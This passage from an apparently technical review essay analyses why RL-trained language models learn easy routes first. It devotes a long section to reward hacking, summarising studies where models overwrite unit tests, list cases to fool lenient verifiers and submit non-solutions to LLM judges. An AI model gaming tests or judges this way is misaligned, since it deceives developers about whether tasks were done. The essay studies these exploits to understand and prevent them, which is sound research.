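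The runs with hints suggest that dilution is not the whole explanation. In those runs, the same 1,000 easy problems reduced accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, although the second copies also gave the hard problems a larger share of training. This small drop fits the theory of Schaul and colleagues, in which interference causes long plateaus only when success on the weaker skill is rare, because hints make success less rare.

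The harm looks smaller on other measures. The chance of solving a hard problem at least once in 16 attempts fell from 32.9% to 23.8% with 256 easy problems, but was 25.1% with 1,000. Going from 256 to 1,000 easy problems made the model much less reliable on hard problems but didn't further reduce how many it could sometimes solve. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 49.6% with only hard problems to 57.2% and then 61.9% as the number of easy ones increased. Qu and colleagues note that the AIME problems are similar in difficulty to their easy set.

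Qu and colleagues also trained the model on just one hard problem paired with one easy problem. They tried two easy problems that the untrained model solved about equally often, one with text very similar to the hard problem's and one with very different text. Adding the dissimilar problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one. The model learned the hard problem much sooner when it was paired with the similar problem instead. The paper is inconsistent about whether training with the similar problem was slightly faster or much slower than training on the hard problem alone.

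The related and unrelated problems made up the same share of the training and started at about the same success rate, so neither dilution nor initial difficulty can easily explain the difference between them. But the experiment involved only one hard problem, and similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar method.

There is also evidence of interference in larger training sets. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked models training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose, but pass@256 fell below its starting value after about 300 steps. The models also became less likely to reproduce correct solutions they had written before training. The second finding is weaker evidence, because a model that switches to a different correct solution would show the same change. The fall in pass@256 does show a loss of ability, but it doesn't show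 which problems caused the loss. *ReSI-Math* (2026) gives a more direct example, reporting that retraining a model on one problem it had learned earlier could make it worse at others.

### Whether the problems share a method

These results seem to differ mainly because the easy and hard problems share a method in some tasks but not in others. Multiplying nine-digit numbers uses the same procedure as multiplying three-digit numbers, and solving a long chain of equations means working link by link, as with a short one. Competition problems have no common procedure, so training on an easy geometry problem may teach a model nothing it needs for a hard number theory problem. This would also explain why training on hard problems alone failed in Ran-Milo and colleagues' equation task, but in Nguyen and colleagues' study of primacy bias preserved more of the model's ability than training on the full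 set of competition problems.

An easy problem helps a hard one if the product of their gradients (the kernel from the discussion of gradient strength) is positive. If the product is zero, the problems are unrelated, and the easy one only uses up part of the training budget. The easy problem crowds out the hard one, in the sense of ray interference, only if the product is negative.

Some evidence suggests that training on easy and hard problems can have opposite effects on a model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes runs that each trained on a single easy, medium or hard problem. Training on the easy problem strengthened internal features linked to simplifying arithmetic, while training on the medium or hard one weakened them. The hard problem instead strengthened features linked to wordy connecting phrases. Because each run used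 only one problem, these differences may come from the particular problems rather than their difficulty.

Gradients for hard problems are difficult to compare because models produce few correct answers from which to estimate them. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined hard prompts that earlier work had described as unlearnable even though models sometimes solved them. Gradient similarity had been 2.3 times as high for easy prompts as for these hard ones, but the ratio fell to 1.5 when both were measured with the same number of correct rollouts. Sampling noise therefore explained part of the apparent lack of a shared method. Performance on the "unlearnable" prompts also improved during training, at about a third of the rate for the learnable ones.

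If easy problems help because they share a method with hard ones, rewriting hard problems as easier versions of themselves should help more than adding unrelated easy problems. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote hard problems this way, choosing versions to suit the model's progress. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier approaches. These figures come from different studies, so differences in the models and problems may explain some of the gap.

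*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that mixing easy and hard logic problems from the start worked better overall than training from easy to hard or from hard to easy. Both orders favoured the problems that came last, which suggests that models partly forget what they trained on first.

Easy problems do not always improve the most. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) reports that the largest gains in writing hardware design code were on problems the model initially solved less than 20% of the time. Success rates hardly changed on problems it initially solved at least 80% of the time, partly because they had little room to improve. Problems chosen for a low measured score tend to score higher when retested, even without training, which may explain some of the gain on the hardest group. Ten of the 156 problems were unsolved both before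 and after training.

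## Shortcuts that exploit the reward during training

The models that stopped using think tags took an easy route, but they still had to give the right answer. In reward hacking, a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. This section calls a route "easy" if the starting model often earns reward with it, so the model must both try the route often and succeed when it does. By that measure, many exploits start out harder than an honest attempt at the task, and in several experiments models improved at the task before they began to exploit the reward.

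### Exploiting, retreating and exploiting again

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. The models could also overwrite the tests, although no prompt suggested doing so. Training went through the same three phases with all five random seeds for both models:

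| Training steps | What the models mostly did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Replaced the tests with new ones | Their own code failed the new tests |
| 10–25 | Tried to solve the problems | Few correct solutions |
| From 25 | Replaced the tests with ones that could not fail | Full reward |

After 200 steps, Phi exploited the tests on 99.9% of new problems and Llama on 78.9%. When they could not overwrite the tests, Phi solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%. Copies trained without access to the tests solved 15.2% (Phi) and 6.8% (Llama).

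At first, the models often tried an exploit that hardly ever worked. A different exploit later took over, one that always worked but was apparently rare at the start. Wu and Tang suggest that honest attempts in the second phase indirectly taught the models what a passing output looks like. A simpler possibility is that the reliable exploit had been spreading from a low rate since the start and became noticeable only around step 25. Counting the reliable exploit separately in the first few steps would help decide between these explanations. Wu and Tang report that "a large fraction" of the first outputs tried to rewrite the tests, but that figure combines both kinds of exploit.

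Wu and Tang argue that models return to exploitation because honest reward is scarce. To test this, they first switched to easy and medium problems. Phi then kept solving problems honestly to the end of training, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, went back to exploiting. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256 outputs. Lower limits shortened the honest phase in both models. The second test is more convincing because the problems and the available exploits stayed the same.

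According to the earlier equation for two solution styles, an exploit spreads more slowly when honest attempts succeed more often. If the exploit always works and an honest attempt works with probability a, the log-odds of exploiting grow in proportion to 1 − a. An exploit that starts at 1% of outputs reaches half of them after about 60 units of training time if honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, about 135 units if they succeed 60% of the time, and about 540 if they succeed 90% of the time. Phi's run on the easier problems may therefore have ended before the exploit could spread. The success rate of honest attempts also rises during training, which slows the exploit further.

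### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

An exploit that looks very simple can also appear late. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that describe several trains and their directions. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A lenient verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains. A strict verifier renames the trains before applying the same answer, so a genuine rule still works but a list of the old names fails.

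The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier, and scored each copy with both. In the copy trained with the lenient verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The lenient score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy trained with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

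Both copies began with the same rate of listing, and listing spread only in the copy that was rewarded for it, so the difference between them comes from the reward. The comparison doesn't explain why listing took 250 steps to spread. Listing requires no insight into the puzzle, but the prompt asks for a rule, and the starting model may seldom have answered with a list. Helff and colleagues do not report how often it did.

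They also tested existing models on 1,000 puzzles. The models listed cases 40 times on the easier half and 458 times on the harder half. Nearly three quarters of these exploits came from one model, GPT-5 nano. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, it found a genuine rule 3% of the time and listed cases 74% of the time. GPT-4o found a rule on only 1% of those puzzles but never listed cases, so difficulty alone doesn't make a model exploit the verifier.

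Helff and colleagues link the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because none of the models they classed as trained without it listed cases. But two Olmo 3 models trained with it did not list cases either. Olmo 3.1, which had a longer phase of reinforcement learning than its predecessor, listed cases 13 times. That would make sense if listing was rare at first and became common only after long training.

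*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a similar effect of difficulty in 13 models using files and software tools. Harder versions of the tasks required more honest work but offered the same opportunities to cheat. Exploit rates rose in every model on the harder versions, for example from 0.9% to 4.1% for GPT-4o and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman tested the models after training, so these figures show when a model uses an exploit, not the order in which it learned its strategies.

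### Experiments that measured initial rates

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that runs reinforcement learning for other developers. In one series, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded it for using one word that the prompt did not mention.

| Rewarded word | Initial rate | Steps until half the stories contained it |
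|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Every exploit here adds one word, so the exploits hardly differ in length or in the skill they require, although some words suit a forest story better than others. The words that were more common at the start spread sooner, and even the rarest reached a rate of close to half by the end. All the initial rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the three rarest words appeared only one, two and three times in the first sample, so their exact order is uncertain.

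Prime Intellect also varied the honest task, which was to follow writing instructions, while secretly rewarding the word "silver". When the model earned honest reward only for following every instruction in a set, which it almost never did, "silver" took 38 steps to appear in half of the outputs. It took 77 steps when seven instructions each gave partial credit and the model could keep improving, but only 47 when there was a single instruction that the model always followed.

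So a very easy honest task did not protect against this exploit, because the model could follow the instructions and write "silver" in the same output. Once every output earned the full honest reward, outputs differed in reward only by whether they contained the secret word. An exploit that replaces the honest answer, by contrast, has to earn more reward than honest answers do.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied exploits of this second kind and controlled how often the model produced them at the start of training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept short texts that contain no solution. They took 14 kinds of these texts from earlier studies and measured how often each judge accepted them. Before training, the model produced one of these texts in only 19 of 174,760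 outputs, and three control runs that started near this rate showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers then used fine-tuning to raise the initial rates, giving each kind a high rate in some runs and a low rate in others.

Lyu and colleagues predicted that the first exploit to spread would be the one with the highest "exposure", meaning its initial rate multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate. The prediction was correct in all 12 of the main runs in which an exploit spread. Predictions based on the acceptance rate alone were correct in six of those runs, and those based on the initial rate alone in two. In six further runs, they chose pairs of exploits for which one of the two factors would give the wrong prediction, and predictions based on exposure were correct in all six.

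None of the 14 exploits requires any mathematics, so the skill required can't explain which of them spread first. It also can't explain why all the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 17% of the time, and none on easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. A more detailed score from Lyu and colleagues does account for this:

p (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

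Here p is the exploit's initial rate, f is how often the judge accepts it, and q is how often the judge accepts the model's outputs overall. The score is the update signal from the softmax model, with the advantage scaled as in GRPO. Suppose an exploit makes up 4% of outputs and the judge accepts half of them. On hard problems, where q was about 20%, its score is +0.030. On easy problems, where q was about 64%, its score is −0.012. The same exploit with the same initial rate would therefore spread on the hard problems and die out on the easy ones. (The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only difference between them.)

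How often the model samples an exploit at the start of training matters most for which exploit it learns first. In several runs, a second exploit that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first, as long as the model was still sampling the second. The softmax model predicts the same for a rare route with a higher reward.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that initial exploit rates are less informative when the training runs differ. They recorded 325 runs on programming problems and noted when exploits first made up at least half of a run's outputs. One starting model exploited the tests more often than another before training but took longer to reach that point. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits within a run, where honest success and the training settings are the same for every exploit, while two starting models may differ in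 how well they solve the problems honestly.

Presenting easy problems first made exploitation take over earlier than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions are left to compete with an exploit the model has already found. Sampling more outputs per problem could also make exploitation take over earlier, as expected if the model must first find a rare exploit by chance.

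In one of the two settings Deng and colleagues studied, models could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. Among outputs that did so, genuine but faulty solutions were fairly common at first, and programs written to fit just those examples were much rarer, but these programs came to dominate. A likely reason is that fitting the examples works on almost any problem, while a faulty solution passes only by luck, but Deng and colleagues did not test this.

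### Exploits that take more skill

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, set out to compare easy and difficult exploits directly. Its *Investigating reward hacking* introduces a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, from trivial ones to some that were difficult for the best open models of the time. One planned question was whether removing only the easy exploits would stop models from learning to exploit the reward at all, but the experiments did not get that far. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of exploitation rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that rise came from honest attempts at a solution that were faulty but passed weak tests.

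EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of exploits and tested them on new kinds of exploits. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. Reinforcement learning can only reward exploits that the model produces, so the rates without the instruction are a better guide to what it would strengthen.

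In a later study, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and measured exploit rates at successive checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the model produced two exploits in about 10,000 attempts at problems whose kinds of exploit were not in the training examples. Four kinds of exploit appeared only much later, and they were generally more complicated than the early ones. This easy-before-hard order arose in supervised training, which did not involve reward.

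Most of the earliest exploits looked accidental. At the third checkpoint, 62.5% of exploits came with reasoning that had no words about exploiting or cheating, but by the fifth this had fallen to 16.7%. Reinforcement learning would reward an accidental exploit like any other success, so a model may start to learn an exploit before it can plan one.

Deliberate exploitation seems to take longer. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) follows a model that gave honest solutions early in reinforcement learning. The model began to assess whether its own answers were correct at about step 27, to recognise what the reward measured at about step 47, and to reason about how to exploit it at about step 103. Sustained exploitation began only at about step 164. This order suggests that exploitation depended on the earlier abilities, but doesn't prove it.

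Models can eventually learn to use more difficult exploits too. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports training runs that varied how hard a loophole was to find. Models took longer to learn the harder loopholes but eventually earned nearly the maximum reward with all of them.

### Whether low complexity explains shortcuts

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that models learn shortcuts because shortcuts are less complex than reasoning. They define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of examples a randomly initialised model needs to learn it.

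Chen and colleagues describe each problem by a shortcut feature S and a causal feature C, the reasoning that the problem requires. They assume that, on the training problems, C adds nothing to the prediction of the reward R once S is known (R ⊥ C | S), and that S takes far fewer examples to learn than C. They conclude that training on final answers leads towards a model that represents S and ignores C.

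The first assumption implies that a model using only S could earn nearly full reward. But the claim that training will favour such a model also requires gradient descent to be biased towards features that are easier to learn. The argument leaves out initial sampling rates, although a policy has to sample an output before it can learn from it. A language model also doesn't start reinforcement learning from random parameters, and during pretraining it may already have learned a feature that would have been hard to learn from scratch.

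Chen and colleagues compared models rewarded only for final answers with models rewarded for individual steps, using 472 competition mathematics problems in two versions. One version follows the usual rules of arithmetic. In the other, the prompt changes a rule, for example by requiring addition before multiplication, and the shortcut is to keep using the usual rule.

| Model | Reward for | Usual rules | Changed rules |
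|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steps | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Steps | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Steps | 47.8% | 36.8% |

These results don't separate the effect of complexity from that of initial rate. Chen and colleagues treat the usual rules as having almost no complexity because the models learned them in pretraining. But being familiar from pretraining doesn't by itself meet their definition, which requires a shortcut to be quick to learn from random parameters. Pretraining would also make the usual rules far more common than other rules in the starting model's output. Following whatever rule the prompt gives is arguably more complex than always following the same one, so both explanations predict that the models will fall back on the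 usual rules.

There are also no results for the models before reinforcement learning, so they may already have been just as bad at following changed rules. In that case, rewarding final answers failed to correct the weakness but did not cause it. Multiplying before adding is also the correct method on ordinary problems, so a model that learns it has not exploited the reward in the way that a model that overwrites its tests has.

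Rewarding steps helps all three models a lot, which shows that the form of the reward matters. But Chen and colleagues do not say which problems the models trained on. If the step rewards covered problems with changed rules, the shortcut would have earned less reward, which could produce the same improvement regardless of how complex the shortcut is.

Chen and colleagues also report a wider gap between the two versions for the larger Qwen model, 35.6 percentage points against 29.9, and suggest that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. But the larger model was more accurate to begin with, and both models lost almost the same share of their accuracy, 45% and 44%.

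Chen and colleagues also looked for the causal feature inside the models, using expressions in which a familiar symbol stood for a different operation. In models rewarded for final answers, a simple classifier could identify the symbol but did little better than chance at identifying the operation. In models rewarded for steps, the classifier could identify the operation from the later layers. They interpret this to mean that final-answer training screens out the causal feature. However, they did not apply the classifier to the models before training, so the operation may have been just as hard to identify then.

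## How to tell the explanations apart

Most experiments in which an easy route won changed several things at once. In Sanyal and colleagues' study, for example, the winning format had the fewest requirements but may also have been the most common at the start. Experiments can separate the causes by changing one and holding the others fixed. Here, an "easy" route is one on which the reward imposes few format requirements, so an experimenter can change how common it is without changing how easy it is.

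### Four hypotheses

A model might learn the easy route first for any of these reasons:

1. Exploration: the model almost never samples the hard route, so training has nothing to reinforce.
2. Frequency: the model earns reward on both routes, but the easy one is more common and so gets a larger total update.
3. Weak updates: a rewarded sample of the hard route raises that route's probability less than a rewarded sample of the easy route raises the easy route's.
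4. Residual preference: the model still favours the easy route when sampling rates, rewards and the effect of each sample are all equal.

For small steps, the kernel equation from the discussion of gradient strength, dz_i/dt = Σ_j K_ij p_j A_j, describes the full effect of one prompt's samples on a route's score. If a preference for the easy route remains when sampling rates, advantages and the effect of each sample (K) are all equal, it must come from something the equation leaves out, such as training on other prompts, clipping, or steps too large for the approximation. A preference could also develop later if K grew faster for the easy route during training.

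The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when both routes earn the same reward and everything else stays the same.

| Intervention or measurement | Exploration | Frequency | Weak updates | Residual preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal initial rates | Either route may win | Either route may win | Easy route wins | Easy route wins |
| Reversed initial rates | Hard route wins | Hard route wins | Hard route wins if its lead is large enough | Hard route wins if its lead is large enough |
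| Larger sampling groups | Hard route does better | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| A few added successes on the hard route | Hard route catches on | Easy route still wins | Easy route still wins | Easy route still wins |
| Advantages divided by the route's probability | No effect until the hard route appears | Odds between the routes stay constant | Odds still move towards the easy route | Odds still move towards the easy route |
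| Partial credit for the hard route | Hard route does better | Hard route does better if it becomes common | Little change | Little change |
| Formats of equal length | No change | No change | Easy route's lead shrinks if length caused it | Easy route's lead shrinks if the preference is for short answers |
| Effect of one rewarded sample | Equal | Equal | Larger for the easy route | Equal |

No intervention in the table cleanly separates weak updates from a residual preference. For that, one has to measure what a single sample does.

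### Changing how often the model takes each route

Supervised training can equalise or reverse the rates at which a model initially uses the easy and hard routes. Clay and colleagues used it to raise and lower the rate of a film quotation, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned on a random mixture of two reasoning strategies to make both available. If the easy route still wins consistently across runs that start from equal rates, neither exploration nor frequency can be the whole explanation. If either route can win, the test does not distinguish exploration from frequency, because both predict that result.

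Fine-tuning also confounds the comparison, because it probably changes more than the initial rate. If the harder way of earning reward is learned first after fine-tuning, that may be because its updates are no longer weak, rather than because its initial rate changed.

Forcing the first few tokens of the output avoids this problem. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of a response into two factors:

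p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Here x is the prompt, c the opening and y the rest of the response. The first factor is how often the model chooses the opening c, and the second is how often it then continues with y. Supplying the opening changes how often the route occurs but not the model's weights.

Forcing Olmo-3-7B, before any reinforcement learning, to begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75% without the forced opening. In the researchers' own GRPO runs, training raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The trained and untrained models differed most in their first two tokens and made similar predictions after that, given the same preceding text. So training mainly changed which approach the model chose, and had much less effect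 on how it carried out that approach. At a probability of 0.14, about 70% of groups of eight sampled answers would contain the opening at least once, so exploration was not much of an obstacle.

These runs do not show which hypothesis explains why a model learns an easy way of earning reward before a harder one, because the opening that spread led to longer and more accurate answers. Wang and colleagues also ran GRPO with the opening forced in every rollout, but they left the forced tokens out of the loss, so the model could learn to write better continuations but not to choose the opening.

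A small change would turn the method into a test of the frequency hypothesis. The trainer could force equal numbers of rollouts onto each route throughout training, regardless of how likely the policy is to choose each one, and include the opening tokens in the loss. However, the model would no longer train on its own samples, and the usual correction for that would have to be switched off because it would restore the original frequencies.

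Enlarging the sampling group looks like a simple test of exploration, but the results can mislead. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group updates the model without containing a particular rare kind of correct answer. If μ is the probability of any correct answer, τ the probability of the rare kind and N the group size, the chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

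For the earlier worked example, with an easy route at 20% and a hard one at 0.2%, this gives:

| Group size | Groups that update the model but miss the hard route |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32% |
| 8 | 82% |
| 32 | 94% |
| 128 | 77% |
| 512 | 36% |

The rollouts in a small group often earn identical rewards, so the group produces no update. Increasing the group size from 2 rollouts to 32 makes updates more frequent, but nearly all the additional updates reinforce only the easy route.

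Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Pass@256 was 75.0% with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32, while pass@1 rose from 36.2% to 39.2%. Someone who compared only groups of 2 and 8 might conclude that more sampling hurts exploration. A fair test would use groups large enough to regularly include the hard route and compare runs after the same number of informative updates.

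Adding a few successful examples of the hard route separates exploration from the other three hypotheses. One example per group is enough to give the hard route some successes, but still fewer than an easy route that succeeds several times in every group. Adding enough examples to match the easy route would make the experiment test frequency instead.

The added examples can have side effects. They raise the group's average reward, which lowers the advantage of every other success. In a group of eight with two easy successes, adding one hard success reduces the advantage of each easy one from 0.75 to 0.67, before any division by the standard deviation. If another model or a person wrote the examples, they may also contain tokens to which the policy assigns very low probability, which can produce unusually large updates. Letting the policy finish a partly written solution, as Qu and colleagues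 did, reduces the second problem.

### Changing the reward or the length

Partial credit also targets exploration, since it can lead the model towards a route it has not yet completed. It is a poor test of the other hypotheses because it changes the rewards. If the hard route then prevails over the easy one, the reason may be that the hard route became more common or that partial credit gave it a larger advantage. Partial credit can also become a separate way to earn reward, as Clay and colleagues' competition problem suggested.

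To test whether length explains why the easy route is learned first, an experimenter could pad the shorter format with fixed filler text until both formats are equally long. Length could matter because a longer format gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and because the original GRPO gives each token in a longer format less weight. The filler may make the padded format rarer, so the experimenter would need to measure the initial rates again. It might also help the model calculate, so the experimenter would need to check accuracy too.

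Wang and colleagues instead controlled for length after training, by cutting responses off at the same number of tokens. Responses forced to open with "Okay" were more accurate than unforced ones at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Some other openings led to responses that were about twice as long as unforced ones but less accurate, so length alone did not produce the higher accuracy. This control tests how well a route works once learned, and provides little evidence about which of two routes a model would learn first.

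### Measuring what one sample does

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, came close to measuring the effect of individual samples. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and sampled 32 proofs per theorem. They then ranked the correct proofs by their probability under the starting model and checked which had become more likely by the end of training. Training usually raised the probability of the proofs that were already most probable, but almost never that of the rarest.

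Exploration can't explain this, because the model had sampled and earned reward for every proof in the comparison. He et al. argue that the objective doesn't favour common proofs and suspect that the optimiser is the cause. But a common proof probably resembles many others in its group, so it also gains when training reinforces those, while a rare proof gains less. The result therefore fits both the frequency hypothesis and the weak-update hypothesis. Training on other theorems may also have lowered the rare proofs' probabilities before the final measurement. Measuring each proof immediately after its own update would rule that out.

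Repeating the update on the same samples helped. Common proofs reach the clipping limit first and stop contributing, so the later steps reinforce the rare ones. With two passes over each batch, the model solved 8,008 of 9,600 training theorems, compared with 7,860 under the default settings and 7,707 without training. The two-pass run also had a stronger KL penalty, but that penalty alone did not substantially improve pass@N over the untrained model. Clipping limits the common proofs regardless of why they were ahead, so the improvement doesn't identify the cause either.

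Researchers disagree about whether rare tokens have too little effect on training or too much. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) strengthens the updates from low-probability tokens. It contrasts this with an earlier proposal to strengthen the updates from high-probability tokens, which was based on the claim that rare tokens dominate training.

The explanations are hard to separate partly because a token's probability affects the size of its update. In a softmax, reinforcing a sampled token raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.98 for a token with a probability of 2% and 0.1 for one with a probability of 90%, so the rarer token moves more per sample. A comparison between an easy route and a hard one is therefore fair only if both have the same probability when measured. Gradient norms can also mislead because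 a large gradient may change the model in many ways without making the route more likely.

### Remedies that double as tests

If frequency causes the easy route to win, removing frequency from the update should stop it. Sinha and colleagues tried this with inverse probability scaling. Their version of GRPO, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome:

scaled reward = r / max(p̂, ε)

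Here p̂ is the outcome's share of the group, and ε is a floor that prevents extreme weights. If the trainer knew the exact probabilities, the scores would follow

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i Σ_k r_k

and training would settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the worked example with equal rewards, the hard route would climb from 0.2% to more than a third of outputs by about t = 5. Under the ordinary update, it never rises much above its starting rate.

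IPS-GRPO gave large gains on the earlier puzzles with several valid answers. It also worked on molecule design, where the reward combined a molecule's predicted binding strength to a viral protein with other properties, including how easily chemists could make it. With 10,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 different molecules above a strict score threshold, while the standard method found 418. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region and IPS-GRPO covered them all. In the earlier grid world with two equally rewarded end points, IPS-GRPO kept visiting both. Ordinary GRPO had also found both before it abandoned one, so a failure to explore can't explain why it did.

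The correction works well only if the group is large enough. IPS-GRPO gives an outcome the same total reward whether it appears once or seven times in a group (as long as the floor has no effect), but an outcome that doesn't appear gets nothing. An outcome's average signal is therefore roughly proportional to its chance of appearing at least once. In the worked example, groups of eight reduce the easy route's advantage in signal only from 100:1 to about 52:1, while groups of 64 reduce it to about 8:1.

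Sinha and colleagues' results partly follow this pattern. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, the trained model recovered 17.6% of valid answers with groups of four, barely more than the 16.0% for ordinary GRPO, and up to 43.9% with groups of 16. Larger groups did no better. With groups of eight, raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.2 weakened the correction for outcomes that appeared only once, yet recovery rose from 27.5% to 42.0%. If only frequency mattered, recovery should have fallen, so the noise in the weights must matter too.

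The success of IPS-GRPO only weakly supports the frequency hypothesis, because the method does more than cancel the effect of frequency. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, seven by the easy route and one by the hard one. Ordinary GRPO makes no update. IPS-GRPO changes the rewards to 1.14 for each easy success and 8 for the hard one, so the easy successes fall below the group's average and training makes them less likely. This pushes the two routes towards balance whatever caused the imbalance. If each sample of the hard route moved the model only a tenth as far, the hard route would recover more slowly but reach the same balance point.

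Dividing the advantage instead of the reward would make a better test. The scores would then follow dz_i/dt = r_i − r̄, where r̄ is the mean reward, and two equally rewarded routes would keep their starting odds. Any remaining drift towards the easy route would be evidence of weak updates or a residual preference. (This is the natural policy gradient, which can lock onto one route when it works from small samples, so the test needs large groups.)

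Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, did something similar for solution strategies. A larger language model grouped eight attempts at each problem by their main idea, and the trainer divided each attempt's advantage by a power of the number of attempts that shared its idea. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, the average pass@k over all k up to 256 was 0.302 before training, 0.273 after ordinary GRPO and 0.335 after training with the reweighted advantages. The frequency hypothesis predicts this result, although pass@k doesn't show which strategies the model kept.

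Pass@k can rise even under methods that can't correct for frequency. *Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained on the average of the best two rewards in every four samples. With rewards of 0 or 1, this treats two successful routes identically, yet it raised pass@256 by 9.2 percentage points over GRPO for one model. Plyusov and colleagues' own remedy reduces the weight of a whole group when many of its answers are correct, so it can't favour one route over another within a group either. It raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%, but a lower learning rate, chosen to match the average size of the updates, reached 69.2%, more than four fifths of the gain. Any test of a remedy therefore needs a control run with equally small updates, and should count routes directly.

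Bu and colleagues tested two more remedies in their simulation of branching reasoning chains, a KL penalty and a rule that discards any sampled chain the model already produces with high probability. They present this rule as a version of the common practice of rejecting prompts on which every sampled answer is correct. But it is much stronger, because the common practice only removes prompts that produce no reward signal in GRPO anyway.

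| Method | Valid easy chains | Valid hard chains | Invalid chains | Easy ÷ hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 2.7 |
| REINFORCE | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 27.5 |
| Rejecting easy samples | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% | 2.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% | 2.9 |

Both remedies left about a third of the outputs invalid, so some of the benefit came from training the model less completely.

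These results give little evidence about why language models favour easy routes. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point whatever moved it away, and the rejection rule stops any chain from becoming too common. The simulated model also has a separate parameter for each step, so it has no shared representation that could weaken updates on hard chains. And the reward in this model itself favours easy chains. The simulation shows that the remedies work when frequency and accuracy cause the problem, but it can't show that these are the causes in a language model.

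### A study that could separate the hypotheses

A small study could test all four hypotheses with one model and one task. The task might be multiplication simple enough for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to get almost every answer right, so that accuracy doesn't favour either route. The output would open with one of three marker words, which makes the routes mutually exclusive:

- In the easy format, the output opens with the first marker and ends with the answer.
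- In the hard format, the output opens with the second marker, restates both factors between one pair of tags and gives the answer between another pair.
- An output that opens with the third marker earns nothing.

All three would be about 30 tokens long. The checker would ignore spaces and line breaks and give a reward of 1 to a correct answer in either accepted format. The easy and hard formats would swap markers in half of the runs, in case the model prefers one marker. The markers can be arbitrary, since Wang and colleagues made "chicken" open a chain of reasoning by replacing "okay" with it in the training data.

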